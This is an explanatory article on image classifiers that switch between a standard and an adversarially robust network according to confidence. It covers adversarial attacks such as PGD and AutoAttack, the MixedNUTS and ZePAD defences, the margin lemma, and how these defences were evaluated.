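# Switching between a standard and a robust classifier by confidence: how the choice is made and how it can be attacked

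## Why anyone would run two classifiers and choose between them

A switching classifier is an image-recognition system that combines two neural networks with a rule, called the gate, for choosing between their answers. Both networks receive the same image, and each outputs one label from the same fixed list. The standard classifier (g) is trained in the ordinary way, only to get as many labels right as possible. The robust classifier (h) is trained both to get labels right and to keep its label the same when somebody tampers slightly with the image.

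On ordinary images, g makes far fewer mistakes than h, but it fails on almost every tampered image, while h still gets a fair share of those right. Ideally the system would use g for ordinary images and h for tampered ones, but nothing marks which images are which. The gate therefore has to choose using the networks' outputs. The most important output here is confidence, the probability that a network assigns to its own answer.

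### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, and explains it with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier scores a class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker can raise the score by changing every value by the same tiny amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by the size of the change, times the average size of a weight, times the number of values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changes that are individually invisible can together raise the score substantially.

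Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear in this way overall, are linear enough for the same trick to work. They used it to build a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value and then moves every value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error.

Any claim about robustness needs a limit, usually written ε, on how much the attacker may change the image. Researchers most often apply this limit to the largest change in any single pixel value, a measure written ℓ∞. Ordinary image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, the usual setting for the small images in this field, the attacker may change all of these numbers at once, each by at most 8. A pixel with the values (120, 180, 230) could become (128, 172,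 238) but not (129, 180, 230). A classifier is robust at an image, within ε, if no permitted change alters the label it assigns.

The limit is a convention. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and said that richer notions of similarity still needed work. A real attacker with a sticker or a can of paint has no reason to stay within it.

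The same paper set out the method behind most robust classifiers today, adversarial training. In symbols, the training looks for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the network's error. In practice the trainer attacks the current network, teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images, and repeats this throughout training.

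### What robustness costs

Researchers in this field evaluate a classifier with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack the testers tried within a stated ε. A stronger attack found later can therefore lower a classifier's robust accuracy even if the classifier hasn't changed.

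*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines two classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes with 10,000 test images. The standard classifier, a ResNet-152 first trained on a much larger image collection, scores 91.38% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. The robust classifier, a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023, scores 75.22% and 42.67%. Replacing the standard network with the robust one would add 1,616 mistakes on the clean test images, nearly tripling the total, and the robust network still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack.

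Understandably, few companies make that exchange. Bai and colleagues observe that robust models are rarely deployed, which leaves commercial services open to attack.

CIFAR-100 makes a two-network system look especially useful, because the gap in clean accuracy between the standard and robust classifiers is unusually wide there. A gate can recover less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with only 10 classes, the standard classifier in *MixedNUTS* has a clean accuracy of 98.50% and the robust one 93.27%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the figures are 86.18% and 78.92%.

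The numbers for the CIFAR-100 pair come from 2024, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists its robust model, by Wang and colleagues, as number one for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with a common attack. The loss of accuracy in robust models also remains a research problem, and *VanillaBench* (2026) measures it in 38 robust CIFAR-100 models from the same leaderboard.

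The alternative is to train one network to be both accurate and robust. Many researchers are trying to do this, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own training method with nine others from the previous five years that address the same trade-off. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is fundamental. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) cites work on both sides, including an argument that a classifier should be able to achieve both on standard benchmark images.

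The reasons for using two networks are mostly practical. Training a robust network from scratch takes a lot of computation, and techniques that help separately may not work together. Standard networks also benefit greatly from pre-training on huge image collections, and it is less clear that robust ones do. With a pair, an engineer can use the best available network of each kind and replace either one when a better one appears. However, running both takes more computation. The CIFAR-100 pair uses about 108 billion arithmetic operations per image, 39% more than the 78 billion for the robust network alone.

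### Confidence and margin

Before a classifier outputs a label, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, if a network with three classes gives an image the scores 3 for fox, 1 for wolf and 0 for lion, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is fox. The confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 0.84, and the margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, 0.73.

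With scores of 1.2, 1 and 0, the label would still be fox, but the probabilities would be 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14. The confidence would be 0.47 and the margin only 0.09, so a small push towards wolf could change the label.

Confidence depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the first set to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the label or the ranking. This does not affect a single classifier's accuracy, but when a system compares the confidence of two networks, it can change the label that system outputs.

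A classifier's confidence can differ greatly from its chance of being right, especially under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an undefended network for handwritten digits, using a generous limit that allowed changes of up to a quarter of the full brightness range. The network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. After an early form of adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%, but the average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. A gate that simply chose whichever network had high confidence would therefore often choose wrong answers under attack.

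### What the attacker knows and tries

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers of machine learning systems partly by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the network weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction to move each pixel value to do the most damage. Black-box attackers lack that knowledge. Some can submit images and see the labels or confidences the system returns. Others use a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial example against their own network and hope that it also fools the target.

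A grey-box attacker knows more about the system than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues on adaptive smoothing, the grey-box attacker can use the gradients of both classifiers but not those of the gate. This assumption favors the defender, since a gate that resists attacks only while its workings are secret may not resist them for long.

Even a single network is less accurate against an attacker who knows its parameters. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks.

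Mądry and colleagues' main white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller version of the fast gradient sign step, often 20 times or more. The attacker starts from the original image or a random point close to it. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of the network's error, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error, and returns any value outside the ε limit to the edge of the allowed range. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final errors clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

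That was somewhat optimistic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can fail badly when its step size is wrong or when cross-entropy, the usual error measure, gives it no usable gradient. Multiplying the fox scores above by ten brings the confidence so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, and the computer can round what remains to zero. The attack then stalls even though the network is no more robust than before.

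Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different error measure. It divides the gap between the correct class and a chosen wrong class by the spread among the top few scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
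- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, again with nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein count an image as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Using several attacks matters because different attacks fail on different models. For one CIFAR-10 model, APGD-CE left the accuracy at 89.48%, but targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. For another, FAB failed on every correctly classified image, while Square Attack cut the accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

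The figures of 0.00% and 42.67% for the CIFAR-100 pair come from AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein present as a minimum test. That caution is warranted for a system with a gate, since none of the four attacks was designed with a gate in mind. A switching classifier's robust accuracy does not mean much until the classifier has also been tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one built around the particular defence, including its gate.

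### Four kinds of gate

The simplest gate outputs the robust classifier h's label when h's confidence is above a threshold, and the standard classifier g's label otherwise. A second design compares the two networks' confidences and uses the label from the more confident one. The confidences are usually rescaled first, because standard networks are very confident on almost every input. A trained gate is a neural network that learns from clean and attacked images how much weight to give each classifier. A certified gate comes with a proof that no change to a given image below a stated size can alter the system's output.

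On the CIFAR-100 pair, a gate that sent every clean image to g and every attacked image to h would score 91.38% on clean images, 16.16 points above h alone, and would keep h's 42.67% accuracy under attack. Real gates sort imperfectly, and an attacker who knows about the gate can attack it as well as the networks. Since g gets nothing right under attack, any attacked image that receives g's label is probably misclassified, including some that h would have labelled correctly. The value of a confidence-based gate therefore depends on how much of the 16-point gain it can recover and how much it helps the attacker.

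## From averaging two classifiers to switching between them

The idea of combining a standard and a robust classifier by a formula came out of work on randomized smoothing, a defence that uses only one network. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and outputs the class with the highest average score. The averaging flattens the jagged parts of the boundaries between classes, where researchers suspect many adversarial examples lie.

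*Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2022) showed that randomized smoothing does not help some classifiers at all. One example is a classifier that chooses between two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of a linear score g(x) = a·x + b, where x is the image and a is a list of weights, one per pixel value. Random noise that averages to zero changes this score by an amount that also averages to zero, so the smoothed classifier is identical to the original. Smoothing does change networks with curved boundaries, but too much noise pushes them towards giving every image the same label, which would be perfectly robust but useless.

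### Locally biased smoothing

Their alternative, locally biased smoothing, swaps the random noise for a deliberate push. If the defender knew that an image belonged to class +1, the best push would be the fast gradient sign attack in reverse, raising the score for the correct class instead of the error. For a push that changes each pixel value by γ, the method takes the new score to be

g(x) + γ · s(x) · ‖∇g(x)‖,

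where s(x) is +1 or −1 depending on the image's class, and ‖∇g(x)‖ is the most that the score can rise per unit of push, judging by its gradient at x.

The defender doesn't know the class, so the value of s(x) has to come from a second classifier, which Anderson and Sojoudi call the direction oracle. They used a very simple one that returns the label of the most similar image in a small stored set of training images. With γ = 0 the formula gives the original classifier, and as γ grows the second term has more influence, until the output is just the nearest stored image's label. The method began as a kind of smoothing, but γ had come to set the balance between an accurate classifier and a robust one.

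Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on telling handwritten eights from other digits, with only 10 stored images. As the attacks got stronger, its accuracy held up for longer than that of randomized smoothing. However, the attacks targeted the original network rather than the combined system, and Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge that this may explain part of the nearest-neighbour classifier's robustness. The method also handles only two classes, and an image close to a stored example of the other class can end up nearer to the boundary than before.

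### Averaging probabilities

*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) extended the method to many classes and replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with a robust neural network. Nearest-neighbour methods get only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, while an adversarially trained network can get 50% right even under attack.

A robust network h produces a score for every class instead of a single +1 or −1, so Bai and colleagues first applied the formula to each class separately. The combined classifier could then choose a class with a very large gradient even when both networks gave that class a low score. Dividing by the total weight, 1 + γ‖∇g_i(x)‖ for class i, fixed this and turned the formula into a weighted average of the two networks' scores.

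They also questioned whether the weight should depend on the gradient. On a pair of ResNet-18 networks, they compared three gradient-based weights with a constant weight of 1, and the constant gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Their explanation is that the gradient of a highly nonlinear network at one point poorly predicts how quickly its output changes nearby.

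With the constant, g has a relative weight of 1 and h has a relative weight of γ. Writing α for γ/(1 + γ), the mixed classifier gives class i the score

m_i(x) = (1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x)

and outputs the class with the highest score. Here g_i(x) and h_i(x) are the probabilities that the standard and robust classifiers assign to class i, and α is the mixing weight. Nothing remains of the original smoothing: the formula contains no noise, no push and no gradient.

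Bai and colleagues average probabilities rather than logits, which matters because logits have no upper limit. Suppose the robust network has weight α = 0.8 and there are two classes, cat and truck. The robust network's logit for cat is 5 higher than its logit for truck, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for cat. An attacker has pushed the standard network's logit for truck to 50 above its logit for cat. In an average of logits, truck leads by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6, so the standard network determines the answer although it has only a fifth of the weight. In an average of probabilities, the standard network g can add at most 1 − α = 0.2 to any class's score, however strong the attack, so cat wins by about 0.79 to 0.21.

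The experiments supported this. In Bai and colleagues' longer paper on adaptive smoothing, averaging probabilities also gave a better trade-off than averaging logits across other architectures, training methods for h and attack limits.

The published system outputs the logarithm of m_i(x), which leaves the top-ranked class unchanged. Most attack software expects logits and applies softmax to whatever it receives. If the system output m_i(x) itself, softmax would compress these probabilities a second time and could cause gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients mislead or stall the attack and the system looks more robust than it is.

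### When the average becomes a switch

The mixed classifier's answer still depends on how confident g is. This is a problem because a standard network under attack is often more confident in its wrong answers than in its right answers on clean images. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues removed the dependence by making g's output one-hot, so the predicted class gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets 0.

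They did this by temperature scaling, which divides all of g's logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Lowering T raises the confidence, just as doubling the fox scores did, and in the limit T = 0 the output is one-hot. This helps the attacker little, because g's confidence in its wrong answers under attack was already close to 1, whereas its confidence in correct answers on clean images had room to rise. Of the temperatures that Bai and colleagues tried, T = 0 worked best.

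Suppose now that g predicts class k and h predicts a different class, y. Their scores in the mixture are

m_k = (1 − α) + α · h_k

m_y = α · h_y

and any other class j scores α · h_j, which cannot exceed m_y because y is h's top class. The output is therefore always k or y. The robust classifier's answer wins when m_y is greater than m_k, and rearranging gives

h_y − h_k > (1 − α)/α.

The left side is the class gap, which is h's probability for its top class minus h's probability for the class that g predicts. The right side is a fixed threshold, t. If the two classifiers agree, the system outputs their shared label. If they disagree, it outputs h's label when the class gap is above t and g's label otherwise. Averaging the two classifiers is therefore exactly equivalent to switching between them, and the mixing weight only sets the threshold.

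At α = 0.5 the threshold is 1, which no class gap can exceed, so the prediction is always g's. The threshold falls to 0.25 at α = 0.8, to 0.11 at α = 0.9 and to 0.01 at α = 0.99. At α = 1 it is zero and the prediction is always h's. The tuned values of α in *MixedNUTS* are all 0.986 or higher, though they apply to probabilities that the system has already reshaped.

For example, suppose α = 0.8, t = 0.25, and h assigns an image the probabilities cat 0.50, dog 0.40 and truck 0.10.

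- If g predicts dog, the class gap is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, which is below the threshold, so the system outputs dog. The mixture's scores confirm this: 0.40 for cat, 0.52 for dog and 0.08 for truck.
- If g predicts truck, the class gap is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, which is above the threshold, so the system outputs cat. The scores are 0.40 for cat, 0.32 for dog and 0.28 for truck.

The output of h is the same in both cases, with a confidence of 0.50 and a margin of 0.10, so a gate based only on h's confidence or margin would have to treat them alike. The mixture switches to g's class if h already gave that class a plausible probability, and otherwise keeps h's class. This seems sensible because, if a photograph shows a dog, a robust network that ranks cat slightly above dog has probably made an ordinary mistake, while a standard network that predicts truck may well be under attack.

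The margin is easy to confuse with the class gap. Bai and colleagues state in a *MixedNUTS* proof that g can correct a mistake by h exactly when h's margin is no greater than t. This is true when g predicts h's second choice, which is always the case with two classes. It fails in the truck example, where the margin of 0.10 is below 0.25 but the system still outputs cat. Using the margin is safe for estimating robustness because the margin is never larger than the class gap. On clean images, using the margin somewhat overestimates how many of h's mistakes g will correct.

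Without the one-hot step, the mixture can output a label that neither classifier chose. Suppose h gives cat 0.50, dog 0.45 and truck 0.05, while g gives truck 0.50, dog 0.45 and cat 0.05. With α = 0.8, the scores are 0.41 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.14 for truck, so the output is dog. This is probably rare in practice, because standard networks usually put nearly all their probability on one class.

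The one-hot step also lets the system work with only a label from g. Bai and colleagues point out that g could therefore be any classifier, including a large vision-language model. However, a bare label has no useful gradient, which makes the system harder to test fairly.

### The margin lemma

The threshold applies to a single image, but an attacker can choose any image within the ε limit. Bai and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers all of them. Suppose h predicts class y at an image x, and α is at least 1/2. If h gives y a lead of at least t = (1 − α)/α over every other class at every image within distance r of x, then the mixed classifier outputs y at all of those images.

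For the proof, take any image x′ within distance r and any class i other than y. The difference between their scores is

m_y(x′) − m_i(x′) = (1 − α) · [g_y(x′) − g_i(x′)] + α · [h_y(x′) − h_i(x′)].

The first bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at least −1. The second bracket is at least t, by assumption. The whole expression is therefore at least −(1 − α) + α · (1 − α)/α, which is zero, and no class can overtake y. (If the lead is exactly t, there can be a tie, which the lemma counts in y's favour.)

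For example, when α = 0.8, g can shift the balance against y by at most 0.2. A lead of 0.25 in h contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is just enough to cancel that shift.

The proof requires only that g's outputs be probabilities. It holds whether or not they are one-hot, and it holds even against an attacker who knows every detail of the system. It would not hold for logits, because the first bracket would then have no lower bound.

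Weakening the condition on h would also require assuming more about g. Suppose α = 0.8 and, at some image x′ within range, h's lead for y over class i is only 0.20. If g puts all its probability on i, it contributes −0.2 to the difference between y and i, while h contributes only 0.16, so i overtakes y. The lemma is therefore tight for the worst possible g, but a particular g may do better. An attacker needs a single altered image that both shrinks h's lead for y over i and makes g predict i. Standard networks are so easy to fool that the second part may not be hard.

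Below α = 1/2, the lemma guarantees nothing. At α = 0.4 the threshold is 1.5, and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no robust classifier can meet the condition. If g assigns probability 1 to the wrong class, it adds 0.6 to that class's score, while an h that assigns probability 1 to the right class adds only 0.4. At exactly 1/2, h would have to assign probability 1 to the right class at every image in range.

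A similar cut-off appeared when Bai and colleagues attacked mixtures of two ResNet-18 networks with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, using the gradient of the whole mixture. Around α = 0.5, accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of what h achieved alone. Above 0.5, clean accuracy fell much more slowly. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the 30% may be too high, but the jump is where one would expect it from the lemma.

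The mixtures in that experiment used g's ordinary probabilities. If g's outputs had been one-hot, g would have determined every answer up to α = 0.5, and the system would have been no more robust than g alone.

The lemma protects only h's answers. The images in range include the unaltered image x, so wherever the condition holds, g has no influence on the answer even without an attack, and if h is wrong, the system is wrong too. The system includes g to correct h's mistakes, but the condition fails wherever g does so, and the lemma therefore doesn't guarantee the clean accuracy that g adds. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees leave out images that h misclassifies, even when the mixture gets them right.

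For most adversarially trained networks, nobody can compute the smallest lead within the allowed range. Researchers estimate it by running a strong attack and recording the smallest lead it finds. A better attack might find a smaller one, so for these networks the lemma explains why a mixture should be robust but doesn't prove that it is.

### Letting the more confident classifier win

The class-gap rule ignores g's confidence. The other main rule compares the confidence of the two classifiers and favours whichever is higher. It is closely related to a mixture with equal weights. With α = 1/2 and ordinary probabilities, h's label y scores higher than g's label k exactly when

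h_y − h_k > g_k − g_y,

so the classifier with the larger lead wins. With only two classes, this is the same as saying that the more confident classifier wins. Making g one-hot would ruin the rule, because g would then win every disagreement. And since α = 1/2 is the point at which the margin lemma stops being useful, the rule's robustness depends on g becoming less confident under attack.

In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) base a defence called ZePAD on the claim that this does happen. ZePAD is for classifiers built on public encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it. A developer can download one and train a small classifier on top, but an attacker can download the same encoder and look for image changes that disrupt its output, without knowing what the developer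 uses it for.

ZePAD has two branches and three encoders, each with its own small classifier. The robust branch has two public encoders that were first trained with different methods, since a change to an image that disrupts one is less likely to disrupt the other. The developer tunes both on attacked images, penalising wrong labels and any change in how similar the encoder's descriptions of different images are. The standard branch has one encoder, which the developer trains on clean images from the task.

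The gate gives each of the three classifiers a score based on its confidence p,

c = p · e^(3(p − 0.5)),

and divides each score by the sum of all three to get a weight. The output is the weighted average of the three sets of probabilities. ZePAD is therefore not strictly a switch, but the exponential tilts the average strongly towards confident classifiers. If the clean-trained classifier has a confidence of 0.9 and the two robust ones have 0.6 each, it gets 65% of the weight.

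When all three classifiers are equally confident, each gets a third of the mixing weight, so the two robust classifiers together get 2/3. But the weights change with confidence, so there is no dependable cap on the standard classifier's influence. If its confidence is 0.99 and each robust classifier's is 0.4, the standard classifier gets 88% of the weight and the other two cannot change the answer.

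Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on public encoders from 11 training methods, against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 10/255. When CIFAR-10 was used for both pre-training and the task, average accuracy under attack rose from 22.41% without the defence to 78.27% with it, and clean accuracy rose from 93.34% to 93.57%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack rose from 13.11% to 86.97%, and clean accuracy rose from 66.41% to 94.59%.

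These are big improvements, but "zero-sacrifice" is a slight exaggeration. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell for four of the 11 encoders, by up to 3.83 points. Much of the large gain in clean accuracy elsewhere probably comes from the extra encoder trained on the task's own images. In a test on animal photographs, removing that encoder cut clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, slightly below the undefended system's 85.01%.

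The confidence rule itself seems to contribute rather little. Lei and colleagues compared it with a plain average of the three classifiers, using five of the encoders on CIFAR-10:

| Way of combining the three classifiers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.69% | 75.84% |
| Weights based on confidence | 93.56% | 77.74% |
| Weights based on entropy | 89.06% | 25.80% |

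Confidence weighting raised accuracy by 1.90 points under attack and lowered it by 0.13 points on clean images. Most of ZePAD's robustness must therefore come from the encoders, two of which are robust. The last row shows that this kind of gate can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Using entropy in the weights removed most of the protection, even though entropy also reflects confidence, by measuring how spread out a classifier's probabilities are.

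Lei and colleagues also used the two branches to detect attacks, flagging any image on which the robust branch was more confident than the standard branch by at least 0.1. This was right 82.52% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 63.91% of the time on house numbers, the dataset where the defence had most improved accuracy under attack. This also suggests that ZePAD's gains do not come from comparing confidence.

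Lei and colleagues argue that a well-trained network approximates the true probabilities of the labels in its training data. A network trained only on clean images should then be more confident on clean images than one trained on both clean and attacked images. They also assert, without deriving it, that the clean-trained network is the less confident of the two on attacked images. Their argument has little force there, because attacked images are unlike anything in that network's training data, so its training doesn't determine how confident it is on them. The undefended digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, stayed highly confident in its wrong answers under attack.

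The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the attacks on ZePAD do not target its standard branch. In the main experiments, the attacker knows how one of the public encoders was trained and on what data, and uses this to build the attack. In the setting that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker also has the second public encoder, but not the clean-trained encoder or the weighting rule, both of which a white-box attacker would have under NIST's definition.

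The results support this. In the test on animal photographs, adding the clean-trained encoder to the two robust ones raised accuracy under attack from 72.47% to 74.71%. A standard classifier under direct attack gets almost nothing right, so it should have lowered accuracy. The results therefore show that ZePAD resists attacks transferred from public encoders, a realistic threat for developers who use those encoders. The tests do not include an attacker who tries to make the clean-trained classifier confidently wrong.

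## When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A switching classifier uses the same confidence threshold for clean and attacked images. It should switch to the standard network when the robust network h is wrong on a clean image, and keep h's answer when h is right on an attacked one. One threshold can do both only if h is less confident in its mistakes on clean images than in its right answers under attack.

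### Counting gains and losses

On a clean image, the gate affects accuracy only when exactly one of the two networks is right. If both are right, they give the same label, and if both are wrong, so is the system. The standard network g takes over when the class gap (h's probability for its own label minus its probability for g's label) is below the threshold t. Writing P for a share of the test images, the gain in clean accuracy over h alone is

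P(h wrong, g right, class gap below t) − P(h right, g wrong, class gap below t).

The first term counts the mistakes that g corrects, and the second counts the mistakes that g introduces. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues ignore the second term because they expect images that only h gets right to be very rare. That assumption is safe on CIFAR-10, where g misclassifies 1.50% of clean images, but less safe on ImageNet, where it misclassifies 13.82%. Still, h tends to be confident when it is right, so g's answer should seldom override h's on these images.

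Under attack, the important quantity is the minimum margin, which is the smallest margin for h's original answer that an attacker can force within the allowed change. It is negative if the attacker can flip the answer. By the margin lemma, the system keeps every right answer whose minimum margin is at least t, so the loss in robust accuracy compared with h is at most

P(h withstands the attack, minimum margin below t).

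The actual loss can be smaller, because the attacker also has to fool g. Raising t lets g correct more of h's mistakes on clean inputs, but it also exposes more of h's robust answers to attack.

Most published measurements are of h's margin rather than the class gap. A small margin doesn't guarantee a small class gap, so the share of h's clean mistakes with small margins is only an upper bound on the share that g can correct.

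The results for the CIFAR-100 pair suggest that using the margin does little harm. Bai and colleagues first reshaped h's probabilities to spread the margins apart, after which about half of h's clean mistakes had a margin below t. Since h makes 2,478 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, g had a chance to correct about 1,239 of them. If g is right wherever h is, the two clean accuracies imply that g is also right on 1,616 of h's mistakes, or 65%. Applying that percentage to the 1,239 predicts a gain of 808 images, compared with an actual gain of 786.

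The limit on the robust loss held less well. Bai and colleagues chose t so that 98.5% of h's right answers under attack would keep a margin above it. h withstands AutoAttack on 4,267 images, so the system should have lost at most 64 of them, but it lost 87, probably because they estimated the minimum margins by attacking h before reshaping its probabilities. When they attacked the reshaped network instead, they found smaller margins. Protecting 98.5% of the right answers would then have required a lower t, and g could have overruled only a third of h's clean mistakes instead of half.

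### How confident the two networks are

The most detailed margins come from the paper on adaptive smoothing, in which Bai and colleagues measured two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The standard one had a clean accuracy of 95.28% and almost no accuracy under attack. The robust one scored 83.53% on clean images, 44.17% under 20 steps of PGD and 40.75% under AutoAttack. Their average margins were:

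| Images | g, right answers | g, wrong answers | h, right answers | h, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Attacked with AutoAttack | (none) | 0.986 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The most important comparison for the gate is between h's margins when it is right under attack and when it is wrong on clean images. The average margin is 0.768 for right answers under PGD and 0.434 for clean mistakes. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. With a threshold of 0.378, which corresponds to a mixing weight of about 0.73, g could override half of h's clean mistakes, while most of h's right answers under attack would stay well above the threshold.

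Bai and colleagues conclude that only a tiny portion of the right answers under attack have small margins. This seems a bit optimistic given the averages. These answers have a median margin of 0.933 and a mean of 0.768. Since no margin can exceed 1, the less confident half must average between 0.54 and 0.60. That is not far above the average for mistakes on clean inputs, so the two groups probably overlap quite a lot.

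PGD also works by increasing the network's error, which differs slightly from minimizing the margin, so the true minimum margins may be lower than the table suggests. The figure for AutoAttack is slightly higher because AutoAttack makes h misclassify more images, and the images h still classifies correctly are those on which it was most secure.

Standard AutoAttack is awkward for this purpose because it discards the altered image when it fails to change the label. For *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a version that tracks the margin at every step of the two APGD attacks and returns the image with the smallest margin. They left out FAB and Square Attack, which were slow and rarely succeeded on an image where APGD had failed.

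The standard network, g, has the opposite pattern. Its margin averages 0.982 when it is right on clean images and 0.998 when it is wrong under PGD, so it helps that the class-gap rule ignores g's confidence.

The robust network h is also fairly confident in its wrong answers under attack, with an average margin of 0.635 under PGD. No threshold on h's confidence can correct these errors. If the margin is above t, the system outputs h's wrong label, and if it is below t, the system outputs g's label, which is almost certainly wrong too. These errors don't make the switching classifier worse than h, but they mean it can hardly be more robust than h. They also make a large margin poor evidence that an answer is right when there may be an attacker.

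### Whether other robust networks share the pattern

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues compared robust models from eight sources, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and various architectures and training methods. In every model, the median margin was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

They first standardised each image's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, to put the models on the same scale. This probably makes the models look slightly better than they are, because standardising itself widens the difference in margin between right and wrong answers. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 0.9, 1 and 1.1 for one image and −2, 1 and 1.1 for another. The margin between the top two classes is 0.1 in both. In the first set, no class stands out. In the second, two classes score almost equally and far above the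 third, which is probably more common when the network is wrong. Standardising raises the margin for the first image and lowers it for the second, where a mistake is more likely.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the models had tiny margins when they were wrong and moderate ones when they were right. The ImageNet models had larger margins overall, which Bai and colleagues attribute to probability being spread thinly over many classes, so that no other single class comes close to the predicted one. A threshold that works on one dataset may therefore work badly on another.

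Bai and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a model's robust accuracy and its margins. They advise engineers to choose the most robust model, reasoning that most good ones have the right pattern. If one candidate has higher robust accuracy and another has better margins, they suggest comparing the share of images that each still classifies correctly under attack, by some margin. This seems the better test in general, since it measures the robustness that remains once g influences the output.

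### Ranking and calibration

Margins are hard to compare between networks because they depend on the scale of each network's scores. Researchers who study confidence more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

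AUROC measures ranking, which is different from calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. A network that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless to a gate because it is the same whether the network is right or wrong. Another network might have a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.5 whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 would find every mistake.

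Ranking matters more than calibration for the class-gap rule because the designer can adjust t to suit whatever scale h uses. Improving calibration often leaves ranking unchanged. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested 16 combinations of standard network and dataset and found an average AUROC of 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling, the usual calibration method. Calibration matters more for a gate that compares two networks' confidences, because a confidence of 0.9 then has to mean roughly the same thing in both.

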